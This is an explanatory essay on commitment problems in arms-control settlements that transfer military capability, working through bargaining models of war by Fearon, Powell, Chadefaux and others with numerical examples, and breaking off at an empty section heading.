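# Commitment problems in arms-control settlements that transfer military capability to a rival

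## What the commitment problem is and how a settlement can cause it

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control in 1961 as all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, including the Treaty of Versailles and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Some of these settlements freeze or cut arsenals and also give one party land, weapons, know-how, money or information, which makes it stronger relative to its rival.

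Political scientists call it a commitment problem when two sides would both gain from a promise, but one will later have reason to break it and nobody can force it to comply. Suppose two rivals find a set of limits that each prefers to an arms race or a war, but the terms would leave one of them strong enough to ignore the limits within a few years. The other can foresee this before signing and may refuse the deal, even though both would be better off if both kept it. This can happen even if the state that gains strength sincerely wants the deal, because it may have no way to bind the government that will hold that strength later.

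### The bargaining model of war

War destroys lives and property, so two governments would both be better off agreeing beforehand to the border that fighting would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops leaders who know this from making that bargain before they fight. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask the same about arms races, which are an expensive way to reach a result that states could have negotiated at the start. States spent about 2.2 percent of global output on their militaries in 2016.

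Fearon used a model in which two states, A and B, divide a prize worth 1, usually pictured as territory. A gets a share x and B gets the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p, but war also destroys value worth c_A to A and c_B to B, in the same units as the prize. A state's war value is what it expects to get from fighting after subtracting this loss, which is p − c_A for A and 1 − p − c_B for B. Neither state will accept less than its war value, so A accepts any share above p − c_A, and B accepts any share for A below p + c_B. The shares between these limits form the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is c_A + c_B, the two states' combined loss from war.

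If A and B are evenly matched, so that p = 0.5, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, then war is worth 0.4 to each side. Both do better than war under any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the prize. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, that range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9. A can then expect a bigger share without fighting, because B knows how a war would probably go. In this model, military strength helps a side mainly in bargaining, so a rival's growing strength is a worry even if the rival never invades.

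The result depends on three assumptions: the states know that there is some true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is; their leaders are not risk-seeking; and the prize is divisible. The last looks the weakest, since two princes cannot both sit on one throne. Fearon replied that states can pay each other, link one issue to another, or take turns. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that even when the prize is truly indivisible, there is a bargain both sides would prefer to war. The rivals could draw lots, with odds that match those of the war, and avoid the destruction of a war. But whoever lost the draw would have no reason to hand the prize over, so the underlying problem is commitment rather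 than indivisibility.

### Why rivals miss the bargain

Fearon's answer has two main parts, the first of which is private information. Each government knows things about its forces and its resolve that the other does not, and each has a motive to exaggerate. If both states in the even match believed their own chance of winning was 0.7, each would hold out for 0.6, and their demands would total 1.2, more than there is to divide. Talking does not resolve the disagreement, because a weak state would make the same boasts as a strong one. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved, while Russian ministers believed that Japan would not dare to attack. Japanese leaders could not correct this belief by explaining how they planned to win, because that would have spoiled the plan.

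The other part is the commitment problem. Two governments may agree on the odds and costs of war and understand each other's aims, yet still find that no deal holds. Powell thinks scholars had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. In 1939 British leaders became more willing to fight as they grew surer of what Hitler wanted, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance were preventing a settlement. Long civil wars are also hard to explain this way, since the two sides keep fighting after a few years, when each knows the other's strength well. Powell does not reject the informational account, and real crises usually involve both problems. In arms control, better intelligence can correct a misjudgement about the current military balance, but it cannot by itself remove a reason to break the terms later.

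Fearon described three situations that produce a commitment problem. One is a large advantage to striking first. He compared it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If, in the even match, A's chance of winning is 0.65 when it attacks first and 0.35 when B does, each side expects 0.55 from a surprise attack, and no division can give both that much. Both would still prefer some peaceful division to an ordinary war, but neither can trust the other to abide by it. Fearon doubted that this often causes war on its own. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of attacking first, he did not find them reasoning that one side or the other would strike whatever the diplomats agreed. He thought it more plausible that such advantages shrink the bargaining range and make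 other causes of war more dangerous.

In a preventive war, one side expects to grow stronger. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bargaining Model of War*, a set of lecture slides, models this in two rounds. In each round, states A and B divide a prize of 1. A makes a demand, B accepts or fights, and a war in the first round decides both rounds. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.3 in the first round and 0.8 in the second, and a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

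- If B fights at once, it expects 0.7 in each round, less the cost, which makes 1.3.
- If B waits, its war value in the second round is only 0.1, so A can demand 0.9 and B will give way. Even if A lets B have the entire prize in the first round, B ends up with 1.1.

So B attacks, even though both sides would do better with a division of 0.7 to B and 0.3 to A in both rounds. That would give B a total of 1.4 and A 0.6, while war gives them 1.3 and 0.5. A would gladly agree to this division, but it cannot credibly promise to accept 0.3 in the second round, because by then it could expect 0.7 from fighting.

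Fearon's own version runs for ever and includes a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a state values the next period relative to this one. If A's chance rises once, from p₁ to p₂, B prefers to fight now whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

With δ = 0.9, a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is enough, even if the war would inflict losses on B equal to a full period's prize, because B would suffer those losses only once, while the worse terms would be permanent.

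A declining state may fight because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, even if it doesn't fear an attack. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but an Iraq that dominated the oil market would have had a great deal of leverage over the price. Fearon also points out that the declining state, B, has a commitment problem of its own. If B could bind itself to fight in the second round rather than accept worse terms, its rival A would gain nothing from growing, and B could safely wait. B can't bind itself this way because, when the time comes, it will lose less by giving way than by fighting.

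### Power shifts that the settlement itself creates

A power shift is a change over time in each side's chance of winning if the two fought. It may come from outside the bargain. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power, and that growth did not depend on anything Germany and Russia might sign. Russia could have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans, but in Fearon's judgement such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. (He adds that the fear of Russia's growth probably did not cause the war alone. It made Berlin readier to run the risk of one.)

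In the remaining situation on Fearon's list, the states bargain over something that is itself a source of strength, so the deal shifts power between them. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The islands mattered little in themselves, but the Finns refused largely because they feared he would use the new position to press for more. The Winter War followed. Fearon says only that this fear may have led to the war or contributed to it, and he notes that private information also complicated the talks.

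In the two-round example, a concession that B would otherwise make can lead to war if it also strengthens A. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 0.3 before any land changes hands. A holds a tenth of the prize, which gives it 0.2 over two rounds. War would give it 0.5, so it threatens to fight unless its share rises to 0.3. If the land doesn't affect A's chance of winning, B would rather concede than fight, since it would keep 1.4 in all against 1.3 from war. But if the land includes a ridge that raises A's chance to 0.8, B would keep 0.7 in the first round and only 0.1 in the second. Together these are less than the 1.3 it would get from war, so B fights.

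Powell shows that whether power shifts through a rival's economic growth or through the settlement itself, the bargain fails when strength moves too far and too fast compared with what the two sides save by not fighting. The source still matters to anyone drafting a treaty, because negotiators can do little about a rival's growth but can choose what a settlement hands over, in what amounts and in what order. The size of each concession is important. Fearon (1996) found in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* that concessions that change the military odds only gradually need not lead to war, while a concession that makes the odds jump can.

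A capability transfer is any part of a settlement that makes the other side militarily stronger later. It can travel by several channels:

- Territory and bases. The Golan Heights, high ground on the border between Israel and Syria, improve the prospects of whichever army holds them.
- Weapons handed over. The Treaty of Versailles obliged Germany to give up its air force and nearly all its heavy artillery, which improved the odds of every neighbour that kept its own.
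- Technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses; a reactor supplied for electricity also trains nuclear engineers.
- Money or sanctions relief. A government that can sell its oil again when an embargo ends can spend the proceeds on its army.
- What inspectors learn. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because, according to Coe and Vaynman, it believed that the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

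A state can take back some of these concessions more easily than others. It can reimpose an embargo, though it cannot recover the money already spent. It may have to fight uphill to retake a ridge, and it cannot take back knowledge.

### Enforcement without a world government

States have no authority above them to enforce their agreements, the way courts and police enforce contracts between firms. Fearon stressed that this alone does not explain why bargains fail, since states keep many agreements that no court could enforce. They keep them when each side would lose more than it would gain by breaking the terms. The loss comes from the other side's enforcement threat, meaning what it can do in response, such as fighting, resuming an arms programme or cutting off supplies. Coe and Vaynman list full invasion, limited strikes, covert action to bring down the government, economic sanctions and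 building up arms in reply. Each of these also hurts the state that uses it, so carrying it out must be worthwhile for that state.

Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) divides international cooperation into two stages. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, then live under it in what is effectively a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but loses if cheating ends the cooperation. A government that cares about the future has more to lose if cooperation ends, which makes the deal easier to enforce, but it also has more reason to bargain hard at the start because it will live with the terms for a long time.

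Repetition protects a deal only if the victim of a breach can still punish the cheater. The gunslingers cannot rely on it, because a man who has been shot in the back cannot retaliate. A capability transfer rarely leaves the giver that helpless, but it does make the giver less able to respond, and it gives the recipient more to gain from breaking the terms. In the example of the ridge, B's war value for a single round is 0.6 before the transfer and 0.1 after it. B can therefore credibly threaten war over any terms that leave it less than 0.6 of the prize before the transfer, but only over terms that leave it less than 0.1 once A holds the ridge. A can then take all but 0.1 of the prize.

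B can also enforce the deal with threats other than war. A ridge does not protect A's trade, so the transfer may not reduce B's power to impose sanctions, and B may still be able to rearm if it has the time and the industry. The danger of a transfer therefore depends on which of the giver's threats it weakens, and on whether carrying out the others would hurt the recipient more than breaking the deal would benefit it.

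## Formal models of settlements that change future strength

In the two-round example, gaining the ridge raised A's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.8 in one step, and the two states had only one later round of bargaining. Most concessions are smaller, and rivals usually keep bargaining after one of them concedes. In Fearon's 1996 model, two states bargain over territory repeatedly, and each transfer changes their chances of winning a later war. It is hard to guess in advance which of two results would follow. The threatened state might fight at once because it expects one concession to lead to another. Or the same fear might make both states refuse any concession, which would leave the territory unchanged and preserve the peace.

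### Concessions in small slices

Fearon numbers the states. State 1 makes the demands, as A did in the earlier examples, and state 2 accepts or fights, as B did. Together they hold territory worth 1 per period, of which state 1 has a fraction x. Each period runs as follows:

1. State 1 announces a new division, xₜ.
2. State 2 accepts it or goes to war.
3. If state 2 accepts, each state enjoys its share for the period, and the new division sets the odds for the next one. State 1's chance of winning a war will then be p(xₜ), where p is a function that never falls as state 1 gains territory.
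4. If state 2 fights, state 1 wins with probability p(xₜ₋₁), and the winner holds everything for ever. The war costs the states c₁ and c₂, once.

The odds in the last step depend on the old division because an immediate war gives state 1 no time to exploit the territory it has just seized. A period in the model is therefore the time it takes to turn new territory into military strength.

With a discount factor of δ, holding all the territory for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ = 0.9. State 2's war value is its chance of winning times this amount, less c₂. State 1 does best by demanding as much as state 2 will stand, which is the division xₜ that leaves state 2 indifferent between fighting and accepting:

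(1 − p(xₜ₋₁))/(1 − δ) − c₂ = (1 − xₜ) + δ[(1 − p(xₜ))/(1 − δ) − c₂]

The left side is what state 2 gets by fighting now. If it accepts instead, it keeps 1 − xₜ this period. Next period it will face another demand that leaves it with exactly its war value, so the square brackets contain that value at the new odds.

Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, p(x) = x, with δ = 0.9 and c₂ = 1. The equation then reduces to xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + c₂(1 − δ)², so state 1 takes a slice of 0.01 every period. If each state starts with half, state 2's war value is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. Ceding the first slice leaves it with 0.49 now and a war value of 3.9 in the next period, which is worth 3.51 today, and the two add up to 4 again. The same reasoning applies to the next slice and the one after, and in about 50 periods state 2 has nothing left. (It may give up sooner. Once it is down to a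 tenth of the territory its war value is zero, and it gains nothing by resisting a demand for the rest.)

State 2 never fights, although it can foresee the whole sequence. Part of the reason is that p is continuous, so a small enough piece of territory changes the odds by as little as one likes. State 1 can therefore always find a demand that leaves state 2 indifferent between accepting and fighting, and it prefers making that demand to starting a war. State 2 gets only its war value either way, so state 1 gets everything the two states save by not fighting. Fearon calls this "salami tactics", a phrase he borrows from Thomas Schelling, because no state can credibly threaten war over a thin enough slice.

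State 1 still has a commitment problem, because it cannot promise to stop after the first slice of territory, and it does not stop. But state 2 can give up each slice without relying on such a promise, because the slice is so thin that keeping the rest of its territory for one more period makes up for the worse odds that follow. As a result of the commitment problem, state 2 loses its territory, but there is no war.

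The effect on future odds does slow state 1's gains. If the territory had no military value and the odds stayed at 0.5, state 1 could take 0.1 in the first period and would then stop, because keeping the remaining 0.4 forever is worth 4 to state 2, exactly its value for war. When territory brings strength, state 1 needs ten periods to gain as much, but it then keeps taking more. State 2's discounted total is 4 in both cases, but in the second it has more territory early and less later. The slices are even smaller when the states are more patient. With δ = 0.99, each slice is 0.0001, and state 2 would last 5,000 periods.

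Real states often fight rather than concede. Fearon lists Finland and Poland in 1939 and Chechnya in 1994 among the small powers that fought great powers they could expect to lose to. He suggests that they may have cared about their reputation or hoped for outside help, or that their leaders faced different incentives from their citizens, all of which the model leaves out.

### Offence and defence dominance

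How far the concessions go depends on how much a piece of territory changes the odds. Scholars of international relations speak of offence dominance when technology and geography make it easy to attack and take territory, and of defence dominance when they make it hard. Fearon finds their definitions unclear and proposes a measure of his own, the slope of p(x) around an even division. If p is a straight line through the midpoint, p(x) = ½(1 − b) + bx, then defence dominates when the slope b is below 1 and offence dominates when it is above 1. With δ = 0.9, c₂ = 1 and an even division at the start, his formulas give these results:

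| Slope b | What 0.1 more territory adds to state 1's chance of winning | State 1's share after one period | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.518 | Settles at 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.510 | State 2 disappears in about 50 periods |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.505 | State 2 disappears in about 25 periods |

The division stops moving when state 2 is indifferent between a war and keeping its present share for ever, which happens at

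x* = ½ + c₂(1 − δ)/(1 − b).

With b = 0.5, state 1's share of the territory settles at 0.7. State 1 then has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, so state 2 can expect 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 from fighting. Its remaining 0.3 of the territory is also worth 3, so it will concede no more. Almost any starting division leads to the same outcome. If state 1 began with 0.9, it would have to hand some territory back, because state 2 would still have a 0.3 chance of winning and could expect 2 from a war, while its tenth of the territory would be worth only 1. Under defence dominance, a state that makes concessions becomes less willing to make more, because its territory shrinks faster than its strength.

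With b = 2 the formula gives 0.4, but this is now a tipping point. If state 1 starts above it, each gain adds so much strength that state 1 can demand a little more the next time, and its lead over 0.4 grows by about 5 percent a period until state 2 disappears. If state 1 starts below it, state 2 has the advantage. State 1 must then keep the peace by making one concession after another, even though it makes all the offers, until state 1 has only a tenth of the territory, too little for state 2 to fight over. The first slice in the table is smallest when offence dominates, because state 2 has most to fear from giving way, yet state 2 also disappears soonest. As long as state 1 can make its demands small enough, the fear of ruin does not freeze the status quo, as Fearon notes one might have expected.

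Fearon shows that most of these results do not depend on letting state 1 make take-it-or-leave-it demands. He calls a state dissatisfied if it would rather fight than live with the present division forever. Peaceful agreements cannot keep moving against a dissatisfied state, because it would do better to fight at once, while its odds are best. If both states have war costs of 1 and b = 0.5, state 1 is dissatisfied when it holds less than 0.3, and state 2 when state 1 holds more than 0.7. If neither state starts with almost nothing and the division does not move back and forth, the division ends up between those limits under any procedure that lets both sides fight. With b = 2, state 1 is dissatisfied when it holds more than 0.6, and state 2 when state 1 holds less than 0.4, so the larger state presses for more and ends up with nearly everything.

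The exception is a slope of exactly 1, where neither state is ever dissatisfied. The slow absorption in 50 periods happens only because state 1 makes the offers. If state 2 made them, state 1 would shrink instead.

Fearon suggests that periods of offence dominance should eliminate small states and leave fewer, larger ones. This fits some accounts of how Europe consolidated, though he admits that it stretches a two-state model. Many scholars think that nuclear weapons produce defence dominance among the major powers. If they are right, a modest transfer of territory between two such powers should barely change either side's chance of winning a war, and the state that gives up the territory has less reason to fear further demands.

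### When one concession makes the odds jump

Some concessions cannot be broken into steps that each change military strength only slightly. In Fearon's most extreme example, two states have their capitals at opposite ends of a plain, with a river halfway between. Each army can hold its own bank, but an enemy with a foothold across the river can overrun the country. State 1's chance of winning is therefore 0 if it holds less than half of the plain and 1 if it holds more, so even a small strip of land across the river decides who would win a war. Fearon credits the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner with suggesting that leaders may also perceive such jumps, believing that they have a chance with what they hold now but would surely lose if they gave up any more. Anything that the states can only hand over in one piece has a similar effect, because the transfer shifts the odds all at once.

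To see what a jump does, suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 per period, with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 and a war cost of 0.5 for each state. Each has an even chance of winning a war, but state 1 holds only 0.3 of the prize. Keeping that share forever is worth 3 to state 1, while war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5, so it is dissatisfied and threatens to fight. War is also worth 4.5 to state 2. If the odds could never change, the bargaining range for state 1's share would be 0.45 to 0.55, and an equal split would be worth 5 to each state.

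Now suppose that any concession large enough to satisfy state 1 includes high ground that raises its chance of winning to 0.8. Once state 1 holds the high ground, state 2's war value falls to 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.5. State 1 could compensate state 2 by giving it the whole prize for the current period. State 2 would then have 1 now and 1.5 from the next period on, worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35 today. It expects 4.5 from fighting, so it fights.

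The largest jump that state 2 could accept on these terms solves

1 + 0.9[(1 − p) × 10 − 0.5] = 4.5,

which puts state 1's new chance of winning at about 0.56. These are generous terms, too. If state 2 had only half of the prize during the handover period, which is closer to Fearon's own version, the limit would be about 0.506.

In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell attributes the limit to a shortage of resources that state 1 can transfer immediately. State 1 cannot offer more than the current period's prize, and state 2 can count only on future transfers that it could extract by threatening to fight at the new odds. Access to credit or help from a third party would ease the problem. In the example, state 1 would need to transfer 4.5 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 3.15 at once, more than three periods' worth of the prize. It would willingly do so if it could, because it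 would still keep 5.5, compared with 4.5 from a war.

As with the ridge, when state 2's war value falls, it also loses the threat that would enforce the settlement. If state 1 promises an equal split for ever in return for the high ground, state 2 can credibly threaten war over any share below 0.45 per period before the transfer, but only over a share below 0.15 after it. State 1 can then cut state 2's share from the promised 0.5 to 0.15 without giving it a reason to go to war.

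In general, the smallest share the giver can defend by threatening war is 1 − p − c₂(1 − δ). Each percentage point a transfer adds to the recipient's chance of winning therefore lowers the share the giver can enforce by one point. In the example, some other penalty, such as sanctions, would have to protect the share between 0.15 and 0.5.

A jump need not lead to war, however. If state 1 already held half of the prize, it would be satisfied, because it would get 5 from the status quo and only 4.5 from fighting, and state 2 could refuse to give up the high ground. Fearon finds that jumps cause war only when one state is dissatisfied, which happens when power is moderately out of balance. Fighting is not worthwhile for either side when power is roughly equal or when one side is far weaker.

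He uses this to repair diplomats' centuries-old argument that imbalances of power cause wars. Critics have asked why the weaker side would not just make concessions. In his model, the weaker side concedes unless even a small concession would greatly weaken it. Rivals that negotiate over arms are often at peace and not about to attack each other, so an unacceptable transfer is more likely to end the talks and leave the competition going than to start a war.

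### Powell's general condition

Powell fits the jump into a condition that also covers a rising economy and the advantage of striking first. He writes Mⱼ(t) for the amount that state j can secure for itself from period t onwards by fighting, and B for the value of everything the states have to divide, now and later. (B here is a sum, not the state B of the earlier examples.) Suppose that state 1 is about to grow stronger. From the next period on it will accept no less than M₁(t + 1), so the most that it can credibly leave to state 2 from then on is B − M₁(t + 1). Add the whole of today's prize, and this is the best that state 2 can hope for from peace. If M₂(t) is larger, state 2 fights. Rearranging the terms gives

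δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side measures the power shift by what state 1 can get by fighting. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the amount the two states together would save by not fighting. In the example, B is 10 and each state can secure 4.5, so the surplus is 1. The jump to 0.8 raises state 1's war value to 7.5, which makes the left side 0.9 × 7.5 − 4.5 = 2.25. This exceeds the surplus, so war is certain.

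The inequality is sufficient for war but not necessary. In the example, it guarantees war only when state 1's chance of winning rises above about 0.66, but state 2 refused any rise above 0.56 even with the whole current prize as compensation. The thresholds differ because they rest on different assumptions about who has bargaining power after the transfer. The lower one applies when state 1 makes all later offers and keeps the whole surplus from avoiding war, as in Fearon's model. Powell's condition allows for the possibility that state 2 gets the surplus instead. Between 0.56 and 0.66, a peaceful settlement exists only if state 2 can count on a share of the surplus. A state giving up capability therefore has an interest in who will set later terms, as well as in what it gives up.

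Powell also qualifies Fearon's result about how large a jump must be to cause war. In Fearon's model, any jump leads to war if one side is dissatisfied and the states care enough about the future. With δ = 0.99, the largest increase that state 2 can accept in the example shrinks from 0.06 to about 0.005. This would be alarming if it held generally, since rivers and mountain ranges are common and most must produce at least a small jump. Powell traces the result to the way Fearon models the losses from fighting. States suffer these losses once but keep the prize for ever, so very patient states give the losses almost no weight.

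If war instead destroys a fraction d of the prize in every later period, the loss stays large however patient the states are, and whether war occurs again depends on bargaining power. When the state demanding territory also makes the offers, even a small jump is enough to cause war. When the state that must give way makes them, war occurs only if the jump exceeds d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 if war destroys a fifth of the prize. The threshold is higher because the surplus from avoiding war then goes to the state that is losing strength and helps offset that loss.

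In his later chapter, Powell concedes that the condition seems to require a very large shift in power, larger than the total the two sides would save by not fighting, which may look suspicious. A state's strength depends partly on how much it chooses to spend on arms. If it sees its position slipping, it can usually recover some of the loss by spending more, so a large economic shock need not produce an equally large shift in power. Powell leaves open how much real conflict the mechanism explains. It may fit settlements better than economic growth, because a treaty can transfer a province or a stock of weapons in a day, before the state giving it up has time to adjust.

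### War as a series of battles

In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that a large, rapid power shift is not sufficient for war. They begin by noting that if a commitment problem starts a war, something must remove it before the two sides can make peace. Earlier models leave this unexplained because they represent war as a single lottery that eliminates one of the states. But 67 of 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended without total victory for either side, so the theory needs to explain how fighting can make a settlement possible.

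In their own model, two states with stocks of resources dispute a prize, and war is a series of battles. Before each battle, the states can bargain and transfer resources. Each then decides whether to attack without knowing the other's decision. A battle uses up resources on both sides and may cause one state to collapse. If only one side attacks, the other is unprepared and bears the whole risk of collapse. A state that stops fighting therefore gives its rival a large and immediate advantage, which is the kind of shift Powell's condition describes.

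Whether that advantage prevents peace depends on what the victim would do if it survived a surprise attack. If it would fight on for a long time, the attacker would lose more than it gained. But both sides know they would want to settle at the next opportunity, so neither can deter a surprise attack by credibly threatening a long war. As the battles use up resources, there is less to win by a surprise attack, and eventually the threat of a few more battles is enough to deter one, so the two states can make peace.

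Leventoğlu and Slantchev give an example in which each side starts with 30 units of resources and the prize is worth 12. Each battle costs each side 1 unit and ends in a collapse with probability 0.18. The two states fight 12 battles and settle in the thirteenth period if both are still standing. By these figures, the chance of that is about 9 percent. By then, 48 of the original 72 units, including the prize, remain. If the states share these equally, each gets 24, so either would have done better to concede the whole prize at the start and keep its 30. If they miss this chance to settle, they must fight seven more battles before another arises.

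In this example, the two states could make peace by the sixth period if they could credibly threaten total war, binding themselves to fight until one was exhausted. If they had begun with 25 units each, the same threat would have made peace possible from the start, whereas without it they fight seven battles.

The objection is weaker against Powell's inequality than against its common summary, "large, rapid shifts". Leventoğlu and Slantchev derive a version of the inequality for their own model, and it correctly predicts fighting in the first five periods of the example. Powell measures a power shift by what each side can secure by fighting, which already depends on how hard and how long the other would fight back. Their model adds a reason why that resistance should vary. The same military advantage can produce a large shift against a rival eager to settle and a small one against a rival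 that will make the war long and damaging. A giver's position after a transfer therefore depends on the losses it can credibly impose as well as on its chance of winning.

Their model has no equivalent of a ridge, though, because extra resources let a state fight more battles without improving its chance of winning any one of them. They argue, plausibly, that the results have wider implications because every kind of power shift works through the same mechanism, but they prove the results only for surprise attacks.

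### Assumptions behind the results

All of these models treat each state as a single decision-maker. Powell shows that when a state is divided into factions, a settlement that would benefit the state can fail because it endangers its rulers. Suppose that war destroys a tenth of the prize, each state is equally likely to win, and whichever faction governs state 1 keeps 80 percent of what the state gets, leaving 20 percent to the other. A unified state 1 would accept 0.45 of the prize, and state 2 would concede up to 0.55. But if the ruling faction has a 50 percent chance of staying in office if it settles and an 80 percent chance if it fights and wins, it will hold out for about 0.61. That is more than state 2 will concede, so war follows. The commitment problem here lies between the factions, because the opposition cannot credibly promise to look after today's rulers once it replaces them.

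The models also include only two countries. Powell points out in his later chapter that a third country changing sides could shift the odds between the other two more than any treaty clause could.

Fearon also assumes that both states know everything relevant, including the war costs and the function p(x). This is a strong assumption even for a river crossing. In the jump example, the giver could accept a transfer that raised its rival's chance of winning to 0.55, given the whole current prize as compensation. If it wrongly believed the figure would be 0.6, it would refuse. If it expected 0.55 and the true figure was 0.6, it would accept and give up its security. Fearon deliberately left uncertainty out and doubted that adding it would raise any difficulty that bargaining theorists had not already met.

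Fearon and Powell model war as a lottery that permanently ends the contest and gives the winner everything. In the example, State 2's war value of 4.5 comes from an even chance of total victory, which few real wars offer. Fearon says he obtained very similar results in a version where war only redraws the border and bargaining then resumes. Doğan, Keskin and Sağlam (2023) analyse a related model in which the states fight only over the disputed piece of territory.

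States in these models also don't pay for their armies in peacetime. Powell adds this cost in a separate model and finds that it can lead to war even when power is not shifting. If two patient states must spend more each year on deterring each other than a war would destroy, at least one of them prefers to fight. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. A treaty that cut those costs would weaken this incentive to fight, so rivals who reject one for fear of a power shift give up more than the jump example suggests.

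The basic models also treat the link between territory and strength as fixed, so the states cannot bargain over the power shift itself, for instance by pairing a transfer of the high ground with a withdrawal of troops. In these models, the state that is losing strength is the one with a motive to start a war. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) observes that the standard models predict that a rising state will keep the peace, because it gains strength by waiting. Monteiro and Debs cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War as rising states that nonetheless went to war.

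## Formal models of remedies: trading power, staging and inspection

A state that is about to grow stronger could reassure its rival by giving up some of that strength in advance. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why this does not solve the commitment problem. In most models, states can bargain over the disputed good but not over military power, although real governments negotiate over missiles, troop positions and fleet sizes. He argues that if states can trade these too, a large and rapid power shift is not enough to explain a war.

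### Trading away future strength

Chadefaux begins with two rounds of bargaining, much like the example in which A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. In that example, B fights at once because it expects 1.3 from fighting and at most 1.1 from waiting. Chadefaux then adds a stock of military resources, so each offer divides both the current round's prize and these resources. The division of resources sets each state's odds of winning a war in the next round. In this model, military resources matter only because they improve the terms a state can demand.

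A can now limit its own future strength. If it leaves B with 0.7 of the prize in the first round and gives up enough weapons to keep its chance of winning at 0.3, B's war value in the second round is 0.6 instead of 0.1. B then gets 1.3 in total, the same as from war, and A gets 0.7, more than the 0.5 it would get from war. A can also let itself grow somewhat stronger if it gives B more in the first round. If it gives B the whole first-round prize, its chance of winning can rise to 0.6 and both totals stay the same.

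Chadefaux proves that the two states never fight in this model, however large the shift would otherwise have been. In *Negotiating Power*, the dissertation on which the article is based, Chadefaux (2009) adds that the result holds even when it is uncertain how fast each side will grow.

B does not have to trust A's intentions. A still demands as much as it can get in the second round, but it has less to fight with. The remedy therefore works only if A gives up the weapons while B can still threaten war, and only if A cannot replace them before the next round. Both conditions hold in the model because the agreed division takes effect at once and lasts until the states bargain again. If A could rearm secretly before then, the commitment problem would return.

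The same reasoning applies to a settlement that gives a ridge to A. When it takes the ridge, A could withdraw troops or scrap artillery to keep its chance of winning near 0.3 even though it holds better ground.

Governments have made such bargains. Russian victories over Turkey in 1769 alarmed Austria, and the partition of Poland in 1772 compensated Austria with territory. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, whose navy was growing fast, destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. These cases show that states trade military strength, but not that they would otherwise have fought. Chadefaux suspects that many more such bargains leave no record because states quietly avoid growth that would alarm others. He may be right, but the theory is then hard to test, since a lack of visible bargains would also fit it.

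### What makes strength hard to trade

A state cannot easily transfer training, morale, experience and knowledge to a rival, and it cannot unlearn them to reassure the rival. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because such assets do little without material ones. Suppose power is the square root of the product of material strength and know-how. A state whose know-how has quadrupled can then return to its old level of power by cutting its material strength to a quarter of what it was. This works only if the rival can judge how much the know-how is worth and the state will accept such a deep cut.

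Money and territory raise a harder problem, because states value them for their own sake as well as for the strength they provide. A rising state whose power comes from these can reassure its rival only by giving up something it wants. In Chadefaux's example, China might not be willing to slow its economic growth just to calm its neighbours.

In Fearon's 1996 model, this overlap did not cause war as long as concessions could be small, but Fearon assumed that both states valued the future equally. Chadefaux finds that war can follow without that assumption. Suppose two states are evenly matched in the first of two rounds, each would lose 0.05 by fighting, and the rising state cares only about the present round. It will concede at most 0.55 of the prize, because it expects 0.45 from war. If that division leaves the declining state only a 0.2 chance of winning in the second round, it can get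 at most 0.25 then. Its total over both rounds is at most 0.8, less than the 0.95 it expects from fighting now. A more patient rising state could have offered more at first and recovered the loss later. Chadefaux guesses that the most dangerous pair is a declining autocracy and a rising democracy, though he admits that this can't be checked because nobody can measure well enough how much states value the future.

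Other countries can also prevent the trade. A state that disarms to satisfy one neighbour weakens itself against all the others, and it may lose more to them than it saves by avoiding a war. Chadefaux shows this in a model with three states, two of which never deal with each other, and no alliances. An ally could make up for some of the lost strength, so the model doesn't show how common this obstacle is.

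Such bargains also need the support of a government's own citizens and successors. Many Japanese politicians and officers saw the London Naval Treaty of 1930 as treason, and that year an assassin tried to kill Prime Minister Hamaguchi, whose government had signed it. A later leader may abandon a schedule of reductions, so the rival has reason to doubt it from the start. But Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* argues, according to a summary by the podcast publisher New Books Network, that uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control possible.

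### Splitting a transfer into steps

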